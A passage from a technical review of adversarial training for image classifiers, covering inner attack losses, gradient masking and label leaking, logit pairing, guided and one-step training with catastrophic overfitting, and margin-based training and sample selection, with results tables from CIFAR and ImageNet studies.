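A KL inner loss can also cause gradient masking. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports repeated CIFAR-100 training runs with the same configuration and different random seeds. One normal run had 24.41% accuracy against ten-step PGD and 20.27% against AutoAttack. An unstable run scored higher against PGD, at 28.72%, but only 10.42% against AutoAttack. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, caused most of the additional errors and reduced accuracy to 12.15% by itself.

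Li and colleagues called a run unstable if its accuracy under ten-step PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. With β = 3, a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1, seven of ten runs were unstable. All ten were unstable with β = 1, and none were with β = 6. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made instability more likely, and it was more common on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10.

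During one unstable run, the network's accuracy on perturbed training images briefly exceeded its accuracy on clean ones, so the attack was making some images easier to classify. When the instability began, the weight gradient of the KL term spiked while that of the cross-entropy term stayed fairly steady. Li and colleagues suggest that the network overfits to the training attack by distorting the loss surface, so that gradient methods can no longer change its logits much. Some runs later recovered without intervention.

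### How both results can hold

Robey et al. and Gowal et al. both trained on examples generated with a margin loss. Robey et al.'s method, BETA-AT, runs a separate search for every wrong class, whereas Gowal et al. ran one search that raised whichever wrong logit was largest at each step.

Training against a single search might teach a network to make that search fail without making the network robust. In the one-dimensional example from MultiTargeted, such a search can follow a class that never overtakes the true one and miss another that could. Training then leaves out that adversarial example, whereas BETA-AT can find it by targeting the other class separately. Cross-entropy may be less vulnerable to this problem than the untargeted margin because maximizing it raises the scores of all the wrong classes, weighted by their probabilities.

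This explanation fits the large drop that Gowal and colleagues saw under their suite of attacks, which includes an attack on every target. But they don't report each attack's result separately, so the drop could also have come from the extra steps and restarts or from the other losses.

Robey and colleagues' results provide a partial check. If BETA-AT networks masked their gradients in this way, their accuracy should be much lower under the attack on every target than under 40-step PGD. It is 0.7 to 2.3 points lower, compared with 2.3 points for the PGD-trained network at its best checkpoint. However, BETA-AT trains against that same attack, and the models that Gowal and colleagues trained on the margin also looked good under their training loss. The full AutoAttack suite, including Square Attack, would be a more informative test. Robey and colleagues used AutoAttack to evaluate other groups'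 models but report no AutoAttack results for BETA-AT.

The two studies also emphasize different checkpoints. Gowal and colleagues compare early-stopped models, while BETA-AT's main advantage appears at the end of training. At their best checkpoints, ten-step BETA-AT is 0.7 points ahead of Robey and colleagues' PGD baseline, whereas Gowal and colleagues' margin-trained models are 2.0 points behind their own PGD baseline. The remaining disagreement is therefore only a few points, and the studies also differ in architecture, computation and test attacks.

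A direct test would train four sets of models, one for each combination of loss (cross-entropy or margin) and search (one untargeted search or a separate search for each wrong class). Each set would get the same number of attack gradients and several random seeds. Comparing early-stopped and final checkpoints under AutoAttack would show whether the loss, the coverage of targets or the additional computation explains any difference in robustness.

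### Evidence from 2024 to 2026

No one appears to have published an independent replication of BETA-AT with equal computation and AutoAttack. Robey's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, includes the original comparison but is not an independent test.

The closest related result is for two-class classification. Robey and colleagues describe work by Mianjy and Arora that reports better robustness and proves convergence when the attacker maximizes a "reflected" cross-entropy. This loss is the two-class cross-entropy reflected about the origin, so maximizing it lowers the cross-entropy of the wrong class, as a targeted attack does. With two classes, an exact search would find the same perturbation using the ordinary loss, the reflected loss or the margin. Any practical benefit must therefore come from how well gradient steps optimize the loss, for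 instance because the ordinary gradient shrinks when the model is confident. The result supports using a separate loss for the attack, but it can't show whether doing so solves the problem in Robey and colleagues' ten-class example, because that problem arises only with more than two classes.

Most researchers still use the same kind of loss to generate the adversarial examples and to train on them. The 2024 survey *Adversarial Training* describes cross-entropy as the common choice for the inner maximization, although it also covers work that tries other losses. Gonçalves (2026) also defines the inner step as maximizing the training loss.

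The AI model GPT-5.4 wrote an adversarial training method for *MLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can improve machine learning methods. The method's inner attack maximizes cross-entropy plus a margin term. The method also changes the training labels and gives more weight to images with small margins or low confidence, so its performance can't be attributed to the inner loss alone.

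On this evidence, cross-entropy is the safer default for ordinary adversarial training, and either cross-entropy or KL is reasonable for TRADES. Replacing the inner loss with an untargeted margin is a poor choice, because in the only controlled comparison it reduced robustness while improving the score under a margin attack. Anyone using a margin should search each target class separately and compare the result with an early-stopped baseline with the same compute budget.

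## Cutting the cost of training on targeted attacks

For every weight update, BETA-AT runs ten PGD steps against each of nine wrong classes, which takes 90 gradient computations per CIFAR-10 image. On ImageNet, with 999 wrong classes, the same attack would need 9,990 gradient computations per image, or about 12.8 billion for one pass through the 1.28 million training images.

Adversarial training takes less computation if the attack uses one target class instead of all of them, one gradient step instead of ten, or both. With one target and one step, each training update needs only two gradient computations, one for the attack and one for the weights. However, the network may learn to resist this weak attack without becoming robust to stronger ones.

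### Random and least-likely targets

Kurakin and colleagues later used their least-likely target for training in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet in batches of 32 images, replacing 16 images in each batch with attacked versions. Each attack took a single sign step towards the least likely class, with a step size equal to the budget. Each attacked image had 0.3 times the weight of a clean one in the loss. A fixed budget made the network robust only at that budget, so they drew a new budget for each image, between 0 and 16 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

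At a test budget of 8, this training raised accuracy against the one-step least-likely attack from 27.2% to 74.5% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.8 points. Accuracy rose only from 1.8% to 3.0% against the iterated least-likely attack, and it fell from 26.4% to 23.5% against the iterated untargeted attack. Kurakin and his co-authors also tried training on iterated examples, which took more computation but brought no benefit.

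Random targets worked about as well as least-likely ones in adversarial training. After 90,000 steps, networks trained on the two kinds of target reached 76.5% and 76.2% accuracy against the fast gradient sign method at a budget of 8. Training with an untargeted attack that moved images away from the predicted class, instead of the true one, gave only 40.9%, compared with 37.9% for a network with no adversarial training.

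### Label leaking

The fast gradient sign method was not finding worst cases for the network trained on it, so that network may only have seemed to do best of all. In a longer run, the attack raised the network's accuracy from 76.6% on clean images to 88.7% on images attacked at a budget of 8.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* describes label leaking, in which a network learns to recognize an adversarial perturbation and infer the true label from it. This can happen with a one-step untargeted attack because the attack computes the perturbation from the true label in a simple, predictable way. By the paper's definition, a label has leaked if the network correctly classifies an image attacked using the true label but misclassifies the same image attacked without it. The effect vanished when the attack used a least-likely target. It also vanished when the attack took many steps, presumably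 because an iterated perturbation is harder to predict.

Later experiments suggest that avoiding the true label may not be enough to prevent label leaking. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking from attacks that never used the true label. In *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, Wang and Zhang (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network on one-step least-likely examples without a random start. Its accuracy was 97.9% against the fast gradient sign method, five points higher than on clean images, but 0.0% against seven PGD steps.

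The gradients at the logits may explain why a targeted step can also leak the label. When the model classifies an image correctly and confidently, targeted cross-entropy gives the true class's logit a weight close to 1, so the step pushes that logit down almost as hard as an untargeted margin attack would. The perturbation therefore depends on the true class even though the attack doesn't use the label.

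A network can also resist a one-step attack without using any label information, if its loss surface curves so that a full step along the gradient lowers the loss. In the *Cascade* experiments, moving along the clean image's gradient lowered the loss at some small perturbation budgets.

### The most confusing class and perturbed labels

Wang and Zhang replaced the least likely class with the "most confusing" one, the wrong class to which the model gives the highest probability. Their method also changes the label. One update on CIFAR-10 works as follows:

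1. Move the image to a random point within the budget.
2. Take one sign step, as large as the whole budget, that lowers the cross-entropy of the most confusing class, and project the result back into the budget.
3. Take some of the label's weight from the true class and spread it over the wrong classes, giving the most to the least likely ones.
4. Update the weights to reduce the cross-entropy between the changed label and the model's output on the changed image.

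For n classes, with v_k = −log p_k, step 3 gives wrong class k the weight

y′_k = ε_y/(n − 1) · (v_k − v_min + γ) / (v_mean − v_min + γ)

where v_min and v_mean are the smallest and the average v among the wrong classes, and γ is a small constant such as 0.01. The true class keeps 1 − ε_y. Wang and Zhang choose the largest ε_y that leaves the true class with at least β times the weight of any other, and use β = 9 on CIFAR-10. Take the earlier photograph with probabilities of 0.84 for cat, 0.11 for dog and 0.006 for each of the other eight classes. Its new label is about 0.53 for cat, 0.0002 for dog and 0.059 for each of the rest. This raises the loss because cross-entropy is largest for classes that the model considers unlikely.

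Six networks were trained with ordinary labels to test the choice of image attack. The table shows their accuracy against the fast gradient sign method and against seven PGD steps on cross-entropy, at 8/255.

| Training attack, one step | Clean | Fast gradient sign | PGD, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 55.2% | 99.1% | 0.0% |
| Untargeted, random start | 89.8% | 55.8% | 48.0% |
| Least likely target | 92.6% | 97.9% | 0.0% |
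| Least likely target, random start | 91.4% | 46.6% | 36.0% |
| Most confusing target | 86.4% | 70.7% | 40.3% |
| Most confusing target, random start | 89.9% | 62.6% | 48.4% |

Training against the most confusing target prevents a total collapse even without a random start. With a random start, though, it is only 0.4 points better than using no target. The least likely class is still a poor choice because one step rarely moves an image close to it. When the network trained on untargeted examples with a random start was attacked, its accuracy was 75.5% under a least-likely attack and 55.4% under a most-confusing attack.

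The paper's large gains come from changing the labels. Against a 20-step PGD attack, a network trained on the most confusing target with a random start reached 43.4% accuracy. Perturbing the labels as well raised this to 55.3%, while ordinary label smoothing, which spreads ε_y equally over the wrong classes, raised it to 53.3%. Perturbed labels also raised the accuracy of a network trained on seven-step untargeted PGD from 47.6% to 53.2%.

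There were signs that not all of this was real robustness. Wang and Zhang's best network was trained with a budget of only 4/255 but tested at 8/255. Its accuracy fell from 66.9% against 20 steps of PGD on cross-entropy to 63.7% against 100 steps, and to 59.3% against 1,000 steps on a margin loss. Their reasoning was also risky. They aimed for small input gradients so that gradient attacks would fail regardless of the number of steps, but gradient masking can also make these attacks fail.

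In Croce and Hein's comparison of losses, switching the attack's loss from cross-entropy to DLR nearly halved the robust accuracy of one of Wang and Zhang's networks, leaving it less robust than Mądry and colleagues' network. Most of the reported advance over multi-step training was therefore an artefact of the test attacks.

On ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255, one-step training leaked labels badly even with these precautions, so Wang and Zhang had to use two steps. Training a ResNet-50 took about two days on eight graphics cards. The largest network they trained, a ResNet-152, kept 26.6% accuracy against 100-step attacks towards random targets and 7.4% against 100-step untargeted attacks. An earlier ResNet-152, trained with 30-step attacks on 128 cards, scored 41.7% and 7.3%, respectively.

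### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, kept the multi-step attack and saved computation by using one target per image. They trained Inception v3 on equal numbers of clean ImageNet images and images attacked with targeted PGD, and added a penalty on the difference between the two sets of logits:

loss = cross-entropy on both images + λ · ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖²

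Cross-entropy trains the network only to give the clean and attacked versions of a photograph the same label. The penalty also trains it to give them the same logits for every class, and so to treat the attacked image as more similar to its own original than to other images with that label.

Even with one target, training took about six days on 53 graphics cards. By a rough estimate, attacking all 999 wrong classes would have taken more than ten years on the same hardware.

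Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 16/255, compared with 3.9% for the same training without the penalty. Each figure is the lowest accuracy across eight kinds of attack. All eight used random or least-likely targets and ran for at most ten steps.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a released ImageNet model with up to 1,000 PGD steps. The attack reached its random target on 98.6% of images and reduced the model's accuracy to 0.6%. Raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 in the defence's own evaluation code had already lowered accuracy substantially. In plots, the loss surface around test images was bumpier than an ordinary network's, so the attack took longer to succeed.

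Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the 27.9% came from different, unreleased models. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) report in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that the released model had also learned to classify from clean images alone, whereas the method's main version includes adversarial ones. They therefore trained their own networks on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller dataset. The table shows accuracy against attacks with random targets at 16/255. The strong attack uses 400 steps and 100 restarts.

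| Training | Clean | 10 steps | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released pairing model | 72.0% | 31.8% | 3.6% |
| Half adversarial, least likely target | 46.3% | 25.1% | 9.4% |
| Half adversarial, least likely target, pairing | 45.2% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Half adversarial, untargeted | 54.7% | 23.1% | 17.9% |
| Half adversarial, untargeted, pairing | 37.4% | 26.1% | 20.1% |
| All adversarial, least likely target | 41.2% | 25.5% | 16.3% |
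| All adversarial, least likely target, pairing | 37.0% | 25.4% | 16.5% |
| All adversarial, untargeted | 19.6% | 15.4% | 12.5% |

Pairing added 2 to 4 points when half of the training images were adversarial. When all of them were, it added only 0.2 points, or two of the 1,000 test images, and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. These gains are far smaller than the 24 points originally reported.

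The results are inconclusive on whether least-likely targets are good for training. Engstrom and colleagues objected that a targeted inner attack doesn't maximize the loss on the true class, which the min-max objective requires. In line with this, untargeted training was 8.5 points better when half of the images were adversarial. It was 3.8 points worse when all of them were, but that network barely learned the task and had only 19.6% clean accuracy. The least likely class may be useful when the full untargeted attack is too strong for the network to learn from.

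### Guided adversarial training

A single untargeted run can also imitate a search over many targets. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, maximize the probability margin plus a relaxation term:

L = max_{j≠y} p_j(x′) − p_y(x′) + λ · ‖p(x′) − p(x)‖²

In a 100-step attack, λ falls steadily from 50 to 0 over the first 25 steps, after which only the margin remains. The gradient of the added term is

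2λ · Σ_i (p_i(x′) − p_i(x)) · ∇p_i(x′)

so each class counts according to how far its probability has already moved. Suppose the clean probabilities are (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), with the true class first, and a few steps change them to (0.50, 0.26, 0.24). The margin still favours the second class, but the third has risen by more, and the added term pushes it more than twice as hard. The attack can thus turn towards a class that responds well to the perturbation even though another wrong class is ahead.

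Sriramanan and colleagues tested this attack on ten robust CIFAR-10 models. One 100-step run came within 0.4 points of a margin attack that targets the five most probable wrong classes, and it did slightly better on two models.

Their training method, guided adversarial training, uses the added term but not the margin. They chose cross-entropy because it is a better loss to train on, and they wanted similar losses for the attack and the update. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, one update goes like this:

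1. Move every pixel value up or down by half the budget, at random.
2. Take one sign step of the full budget that raises cross-entropy + λ · ‖p(x′) − p(x)‖², and clip the result to the budget.
3. Update the weights to reduce the cross-entropy on the clean image plus λ · ‖p(x′) − p(x)‖².

The noise in step 1 is necessary because the squared distance has zero gradient at the clean image. The attack leaves out the added term in every second update to vary the examples. The weight λ starts at 10 and, instead of decaying, rises to 40 at the second cut in the learning rate, when the loss surface tends to become less smooth. The update closely resembles TRADES but uses a squared distance in place of the KL divergence.

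The table shows Sriramanan and colleagues' ResNet-18 results at 8/255. The other one-step method trains on adversarial examples generated by the fast gradient sign method with a random start.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 500 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, random start | 82.83% | 46.03% | 43.12% |
| Guided, one step | 80.49% | 53.08% | 47.30% |
| PGD | 82.67% | 46.96% | 44.57% |
| TRADES | 81.73% | 52.16% | 48.75% |

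Guided training beat the other one-step method by about four points and also beat multi-step PGD training. TRADES is more robust than guided training under AutoAttack, although guided training appears more robust under a 500-step PGD attack.

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) later independently reimplemented more than 20 fast training methods with the same architecture, schedule and data, and ran each three times. On CIFAR-10, guided training scored 49.15% against AutoAttack after 2,876 seconds of training. PGD training scored 44.33% after 6,954 seconds, or 50.49% after 7,027 seconds when it also averaged the network's weights. The comparison with the weight-averaged version is fairer, since Pan and Yao describe weight averaging as standard for every method in the benchmark. In that comparison, guided training scored 1.3 points lower but took 59% less time.

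It did much worse on CIFAR-100, with 65.52% clean accuracy but only 22.06% against AutoAttack. The benchmark's multi-step reference reached about 26.9%.

The guided attack adds little to training that already uses many steps. Sriramanan and colleagues used a ten-step version in every second TRADES update, which raised accuracy against AutoAttack by 0.9 points on ResNet-18 and by 0.1 on a wide network. They conclude that attack strength limits one-step training, while the amount of data limits multi-step training.

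### Sudden failure of one-step training

One-step training can run normally for many epochs before the model suddenly loses almost all of its robustness. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, and it happens much faster than robust overfitting. *SORA* (2026) reports that accuracy against multi-step attacks drops to zero within a few epochs, while accuracy against the fast gradient sign method rises rapidly.

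*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports training a ResNet-18 on one-step untargeted examples with perturbations of up to 8/255. The network's accuracy against ten-step PGD on validation images fell from 45% to 0.5% between one epoch and the next. This drop occurred between epochs 19 and 21 with all three random seeds.

Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. In the 100 batches that contained the failure, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the one-step training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0, so the one-step attack no longer pointed towards the adversarial examples that PGD could find. From then on, the network was in effect training on clean data. The failure was not visible in the training loss, clean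 accuracy or one-step accuracy.

The cosine declines over 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapses, which gives a short warning. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports another early sign, which is that shortly before the collapse, the attack begins to lower the loss on a few training images instead of raising it. Images also fail in a partly predictable order, starting with those on which the healthy network had the smallest logit margins. Pan measured a rank correlation of 0.48 between the orders in two independently trained networks.

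The attack used for monitoring must run for enough steps to reveal the failure. Three were too few, since accuracy against three-step PGD rose to 86% after the failure. Benchmark results for a method called ELLE suggest that even ten can be too few. Over three runs, its mean accuracy was 50.74% against ten-step PGD (standard deviation 3.46) but 32.46% against AutoAttack (standard deviation 25.27). Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would give those AutoAttack figures, so one run had probably failed without ten-step PGD revealing it.

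A random start makes the failure less likely but doesn't rule it out, especially at larger perturbation budgets. Wang and Zhang saw it return on CIFAR-10 when they trained at 12/255 or 16/255. Other remedies adapt the step size to each image, or penalize the network when an attack lowers the loss.

Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever validation robustness drops by more than a set amount. The averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy against ten-step PGD throughout the failure. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the failed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed about three quarters of the robustness, so minimizing that loss did little to move the weights back.

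The reset doesn't prevent failure in plain one-step training, where the average eventually drifts too. It needs a stronger base method, which penalizes differences between clean and attacked logits much as logit pairing does. Half of that method's CIFAR-10 runs failed without the reset, and none failed with it. AutoAttack accuracy was 50.45% on CIFAR-10 and 27.15% on CIFAR-100, about the same as the multi-step reference, and training on CIFAR-100 took roughly half as long. No other group has yet confirmed these results.

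### Cheaper multi-step training

Trainers can also keep the multi-step attack and apply it to fewer images. The method in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) applies PGD to only a selected part of each batch. On CIFAR-10, this cut training time from 255.62 to 198.53 minutes. That is a speedup of only about 1.3 times, although the paper describes it as a nearly twofold reduction.

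None of the recent training methods described here saves computation by choosing targets, but work on attacks suggests two ways to do it. *Opportunistic Target Selection* starts with an untargeted search, then fixes the leading wrong class as its target. Switching after 5 iterations worked as well as switching after 500, because the ranking of the classes settles early, while random targets did very badly. A ten-step training attack could spend two steps finding a target and eight pursuing it, using no more computation than ordinary PGD. The gain might be small, since fixing a target made no significant difference on the two adversarially trained networks in that study.

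The other way is to attack only the two wrong classes with the largest logits, as Gowal and colleagues did in some of their evaluations. This needs 20 gradient computations per image instead of 90, but no one has tested whether two targets are enough for training.

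## Using margins in the loss that updates the model

Most of the training methods described so far update the weights with cross-entropy, whatever loss the attack uses. The update can also use margins, either by rewarding large ones or by focusing on images with small ones. The word "margin" has two meanings in this work, and only one is a measure of robustness.

### Logit margin and input margin

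The logit margin of an image is the true class's logit minus the largest wrong logit. The input margin is the distance from the image to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong:

d(x, y) = the smallest ‖δ‖ such that the classifier misclassifies x + δ

Both margins are zero at the decision boundary. An image is robust at a budget of ε exactly when its input margin is greater than ε.

Multiplying every logit by 10 turns (10, 4, 0) into (100, 40, 0), which raises the logit margin from 6 to 60. No prediction changes, so the input margin stays the same. If a training loss rewarded large logit margins without controlling their scale, training could lower the loss just by enlarging the last layer's weights.

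The relationship between the two margins can also vary from image to image within one network. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (Asante, Tetteh and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-class linear classifier with logits (A − n·s, 0), where s is the distance moved in a fixed direction. The logit margin at the original image is A, and the boundary is at a distance of A/n. With A = 20 and n = 1,000, that distance is 0.02. With A = 1 and n = 2, it is 0.5, so the image with the smaller logit margin is 25 times further from the boundary.

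Asante and colleagues use this classifier to prove that an image can have an arbitrarily large logit margin while its logits change arbitrarily fast nearby. Steep logits alone don't make an image vulnerable, because raising A and n together doesn't move the boundary. If the logit margin falls by at most K per unit of distance, the input margin is at least the logit margin divided by K.

Some defences therefore try to limit K. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) point out that a limit enforced only at the training images gives little assurance about nearby inputs, while a limit enforced everywhere often reduces accuracy. They judged that such methods had not yet achieved strong robustness.

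### Max-margin adversarial training

Ding and colleagues increase the input margin itself. They object to giving every image the same budget, because a small budget leaves the model vulnerable, a large one costs accuracy, and some images are naturally closer to another class than others. Their objective adds up two kinds of terms:

- for a correctly classified image, max(0, d_max − d(x, y))
- for a misclassified image, β times an ordinary classification loss on the clean image

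Minimizing the first term increases an image's distance to the boundary until it reaches d_max, after which the image no longer contributes to the term. The constant β sets the balance between the two terms.

The distance to the shortest successful perturbation δ* is hard to differentiate because δ* has to be found by a search, and the set of successful perturbations changes with the weights. Ding and colleagues show that the trainer can find δ*, hold it fixed, and update the weights to lower the margin loss at x + δ*.

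To see why this works, suppose the margin loss is −6 + 6s after moving a distance s towards the boundary. It reaches zero at s = 1. If a weight update lowers the loss at that point to −0.6, the point is now on the correct side. With the same slope, the new boundary is at s = 1.1. For smooth losses and norms, the general rule is

∇_θ d = −C · ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

where L is the margin loss and C is positive. For L2 distance, C is 1 divided by the length of the loss's gradient with respect to the pixels, so the same reduction in loss moves the boundary less where the loss is steep. The formula printed in the paper lacks the minus sign, but the method does reduce the loss, as the corrected formula requires. For networks with kinks, Ding and colleagues prove the weaker result that reducing the loss at δ* increases the distance. Both results assume that the shortest successful perturbation is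 unique.

Training with a fixed budget doesn't always have this effect. Ding and colleagues show that it raises a lower bound on an image's distance from the decision boundary if the budget is smaller than that distance, but only an upper bound if the budget is larger. For example, if the boundary is 2/255 away and the budget is 8/255, PGD can return a point far beyond the boundary. Reducing the loss at that point doesn't necessarily move the nearest part of the boundary.

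### The soft logit margin

The gradient of the margin loss jumps whenever a different wrong class takes the lead, and Ding and colleagues found that this made training unstable. They replaced the largest wrong logit with a smooth approximation that includes all the wrong classes:

soft margin loss = log(Σ_{i≠y} exp(z_i)) − z_y

In the earlier ten-class example, the logits are 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for the rest. The margin loss is −2 and the soft margin loss is −1.66. The soft margin loss is never smaller than the margin loss and exceeds it by at most log(n − 1) for n classes, or about 2.2 for ten classes.

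The soft margin loss also equals log((1 − p_y)/p_y), so it reaches zero when the true class's probability falls to one half. A classifier can still be correct at that point if several wrong classes share the other half. The distance to this soft boundary is therefore never greater than the input margin, so increasing it raises a lower bound on that margin.

The gradient of cross-entropy is the gradient of the soft margin loss multiplied by 1 − p_y. At the soft boundary this factor is one half for every image, so the two losses give the same update up to a constant factor. Ding and colleagues therefore use the margin to choose which perturbed image to train on, and update the weights with the usual cross-entropy loss on that image.

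One update works as follows:

1. Run PGD on each correctly classified image with an initial budget, and keep the direction of the resulting perturbation.
2. If the perturbation succeeds, search by bisection between zero and its current length for the point where the soft margin loss is zero. If it fails, search between its current length and a set maximum.
3. Compute cross-entropy at that point for images whose distance is below d_max, and on the clean image for those the model misclassifies.
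4. Update the weights to reduce the sum.

With an initial budget of 8/255, this might give one image a perturbation of 5/255 and another 11/255. These sizes change as the network learns. The bisection needs only forward passes, so PGD still accounts for most of the computation.

The method's weak point is the search for δ*, because PGD may choose a direction that doesn't lead to the nearest part of the boundary. The method then overestimates the distance to the boundary and trains on a point farther away than the nearest boundary point, where the guarantee no longer holds.

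Ding and colleagues report that their method achieves higher robust accuracy than fixed-budget training, averaged over a range of test budgets, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under both L-infinity and L2 norms. Their models matched the best fixed-budget models, whose budgets had been tuned for each setting, and ensembles of such models. Results depended little on the method's own settings, so its main benefit is that the trainer doesn't have to find the right budget by trial and error. These experiments predate the general use of AutoAttack, so they are weaker evidence of robustness than a current evaluation would be.

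The value of a larger average distance to the boundary also depends on the attacker. If each perturbation is limited to 8/255, moving an image's boundary from 9/255 to 12/255 away doesn't affect whether an attack can succeed. It does matter if the attacker can use smaller perturbations on some images and larger ones on others. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, tested a CIFAR-10 network with 84.59% clean accuracy against both kinds of attack. AutoAttack, limited to 8/255 per image, reduced accuracy to 55.54%. An attack that limited only the root-mean-square size of the perturbations across images to 8/255 reduced it to 25.19%, because it could concentrate on images near the boundary and ignore those that needed large perturbations.

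### Selecting images by logit margin

Finding each image's input margin takes an attack, whereas its logit margin takes one forward pass. Some methods therefore use a small logit margin as a sign that an image is close to the boundary. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* uses it to decide which images in a batch to attack. Each image gets the weight

w(x) = 1 / (|logit margin| + a small constant)

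and the trainer draws a quarter of the batch at random, with probabilities proportional to these weights. In a batch of four images with logit margins of 0.5, 2, 4 and −4, the weights are about 2, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If the trainer draws one image, the first has a 67% chance of selection. The selected images go through ten-step PGD, and the loss is their average cross-entropy plus a multiple of the average clean cross-entropy over the whole batch. For the first two epochs the selection is uniformly random, because the margins of an untrained network mean little.

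Rescaling all the logits barely affects this rule, since it multiplies every weight by nearly the same factor. Differences in steepness between images remain a problem. The absolute value also gives a badly misclassified image as little weight as one classified correctly by the same margin.

Asante and colleagues argue that a trainer should examine the area around each image instead. Their score compares the logits of an image x with those of an altered copy T(x), which may be flipped, shifted or partly erased:

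s(x) = ‖z(x) − z(T(x))‖₂ / (‖x − T(x)‖₂ + a small constant)

They attack the 20% or 30% of images with the highest scores and train on clean versions of the rest. They also reran margin-based selection and got a different result. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy from both papers. The first attacked 25% of the images during training and tested a ResNet-18 with 40 PGD steps, while the second attacked 20% and tested a PreActResNet-18 with 50 steps.

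| Images attacked in training | *Scaling Adversarial Training* | Asante and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All | 38.02% | 36.09% |
| Random selection | 30.23% | 31.95% |
| Small logit margin | 40.25% | 31.92% |
| Gradient close to the batch average | 32.19% | – |
| High local-stability score | – | 38.49% |

Selecting by logit margin beats random selection by ten points in the first paper, but the two are level in the rerun. In the rerun, random selection does better on Tiny ImageNet (8.79% against 5.85%), while the logit margin does better on CIFAR-100 (12.83% against 10.22%). The benefit of margin-based selection is therefore not well established.

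The advantage of both proposed methods over attacking every image is also doubtful, because their baselines are weak. For comparison, Wang and colleagues' PGD-trained PreActResNet-18 reached 47.51% against AutoAttack, a more demanding test than PGD. Training on attacked images converges slowly, so a mostly clean batch may look better only because training stopped too early. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* lists AutoAttack among its tests but gives results only for PGD, and Asante and colleagues also report only PGD. Neither paper rules out gradient masking.

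Asante and colleagues prove that their score never exceeds the steepest change in the logits within a neighbourhood containing both versions of the image. But flipping a photograph usually changes its pixels by far more than 8/255, so that neighbourhood is much larger than the attacker's budget. A high score shows that the network is sensitive to flips and crops, but not necessarily that a small perturbation can fool it.

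The running times also need checking. Asante and colleagues report that training on every attacked image took 18.73 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 36.63 on CIFAR-100, although the two datasets have the same number of training images. Their own method took about 16 minutes on both. Margin-based selection took nearly 100 minutes, five times as long as attacking every CIFAR-10 image. Computing the margin takes only one forward pass, so the difference is probably due to the implementation.

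### Reweighting and one-vs-the-rest losses

A trainer can instead attack every image and give some of them more weight in the update. Geometry-aware reweighting (Zhang et al., 2020) counts the PGD steps needed to fool the network on each image and gives more weight to images that need fewer. The method improved accuracy against PGD on cross-entropy, but the gain disappeared under AutoAttack and under attacks that rescale the logits.

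Kanai and colleagues (2023) traced this failure to small logit margins. They found that reweighting reduced the margins of the less important images without increasing those of the important ones. Their remedy switches from cross-entropy to a one-vs-the-rest loss on images with small logit margins. This loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

L_OVR = log(1 + exp(−z_y)) + Σ_{i≠y} log(1 + exp(z_i))

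Cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits, while the one-vs-the-rest loss also depends on whether each logit is positive or negative. For logits of (10, 4, 0), with the true class first, cross-entropy is 0.0025 and pushes the runner-up down with a weight of 0.0025. The one-vs-the-rest loss is 4.71, and its weight on the runner-up is 0.98. Subtracting 7 from every logit gives (3, −3, −7), which leaves cross-entropy unchanged but reduces the one-vs-the-rest loss to 0.10.

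Kanai and colleagues report that their method has better accuracy against AutoAttack than the reweighting methods. This is stronger evidence of robustness than the larger logit margins, since a network can also lower this loss by scaling up logits that already have the right signs.

GPT-5.4's training method in *MLS-Bench*, described earlier, also gives more weight to images with small margins. The benchmark compares each submission with ordinary training, PGD training, TRADES, MART and a version of TRADES that also perturbs the network's weights, on four combinations of network and dataset. On each measure, the worst of these baselines scores 0 and the best scores 50.

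The benchmark's published averages don't show how well GPT-5.4's margin-based training method did by itself, because they combine adversarial training with seven other tasks, including attacks, privacy and removing learned information. Across the eight tasks, GPT-5.4 averaged 31.8 on its first attempt and 39.4 on its final submission, the highest final average of the five AI models tested. The best human methods for each task had an average of 45.6.

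### Which losses lead to low robust error

As noted earlier, no convex surrogate loss is consistent when an attacker can perturb the inputs. A classifier can therefore come close to the lowest possible loss and still make far more errors than necessary, even with a perfect attack and a perfect optimizer.

An example shows how this happens with cross-entropy. Suppose every image in some region is equally likely to belong to either of two classes, and an attacker can move from any image in the region to any other. A classifier does best by always predicting the same class there. It is then wrong half the time, and no attack can raise its error rate.

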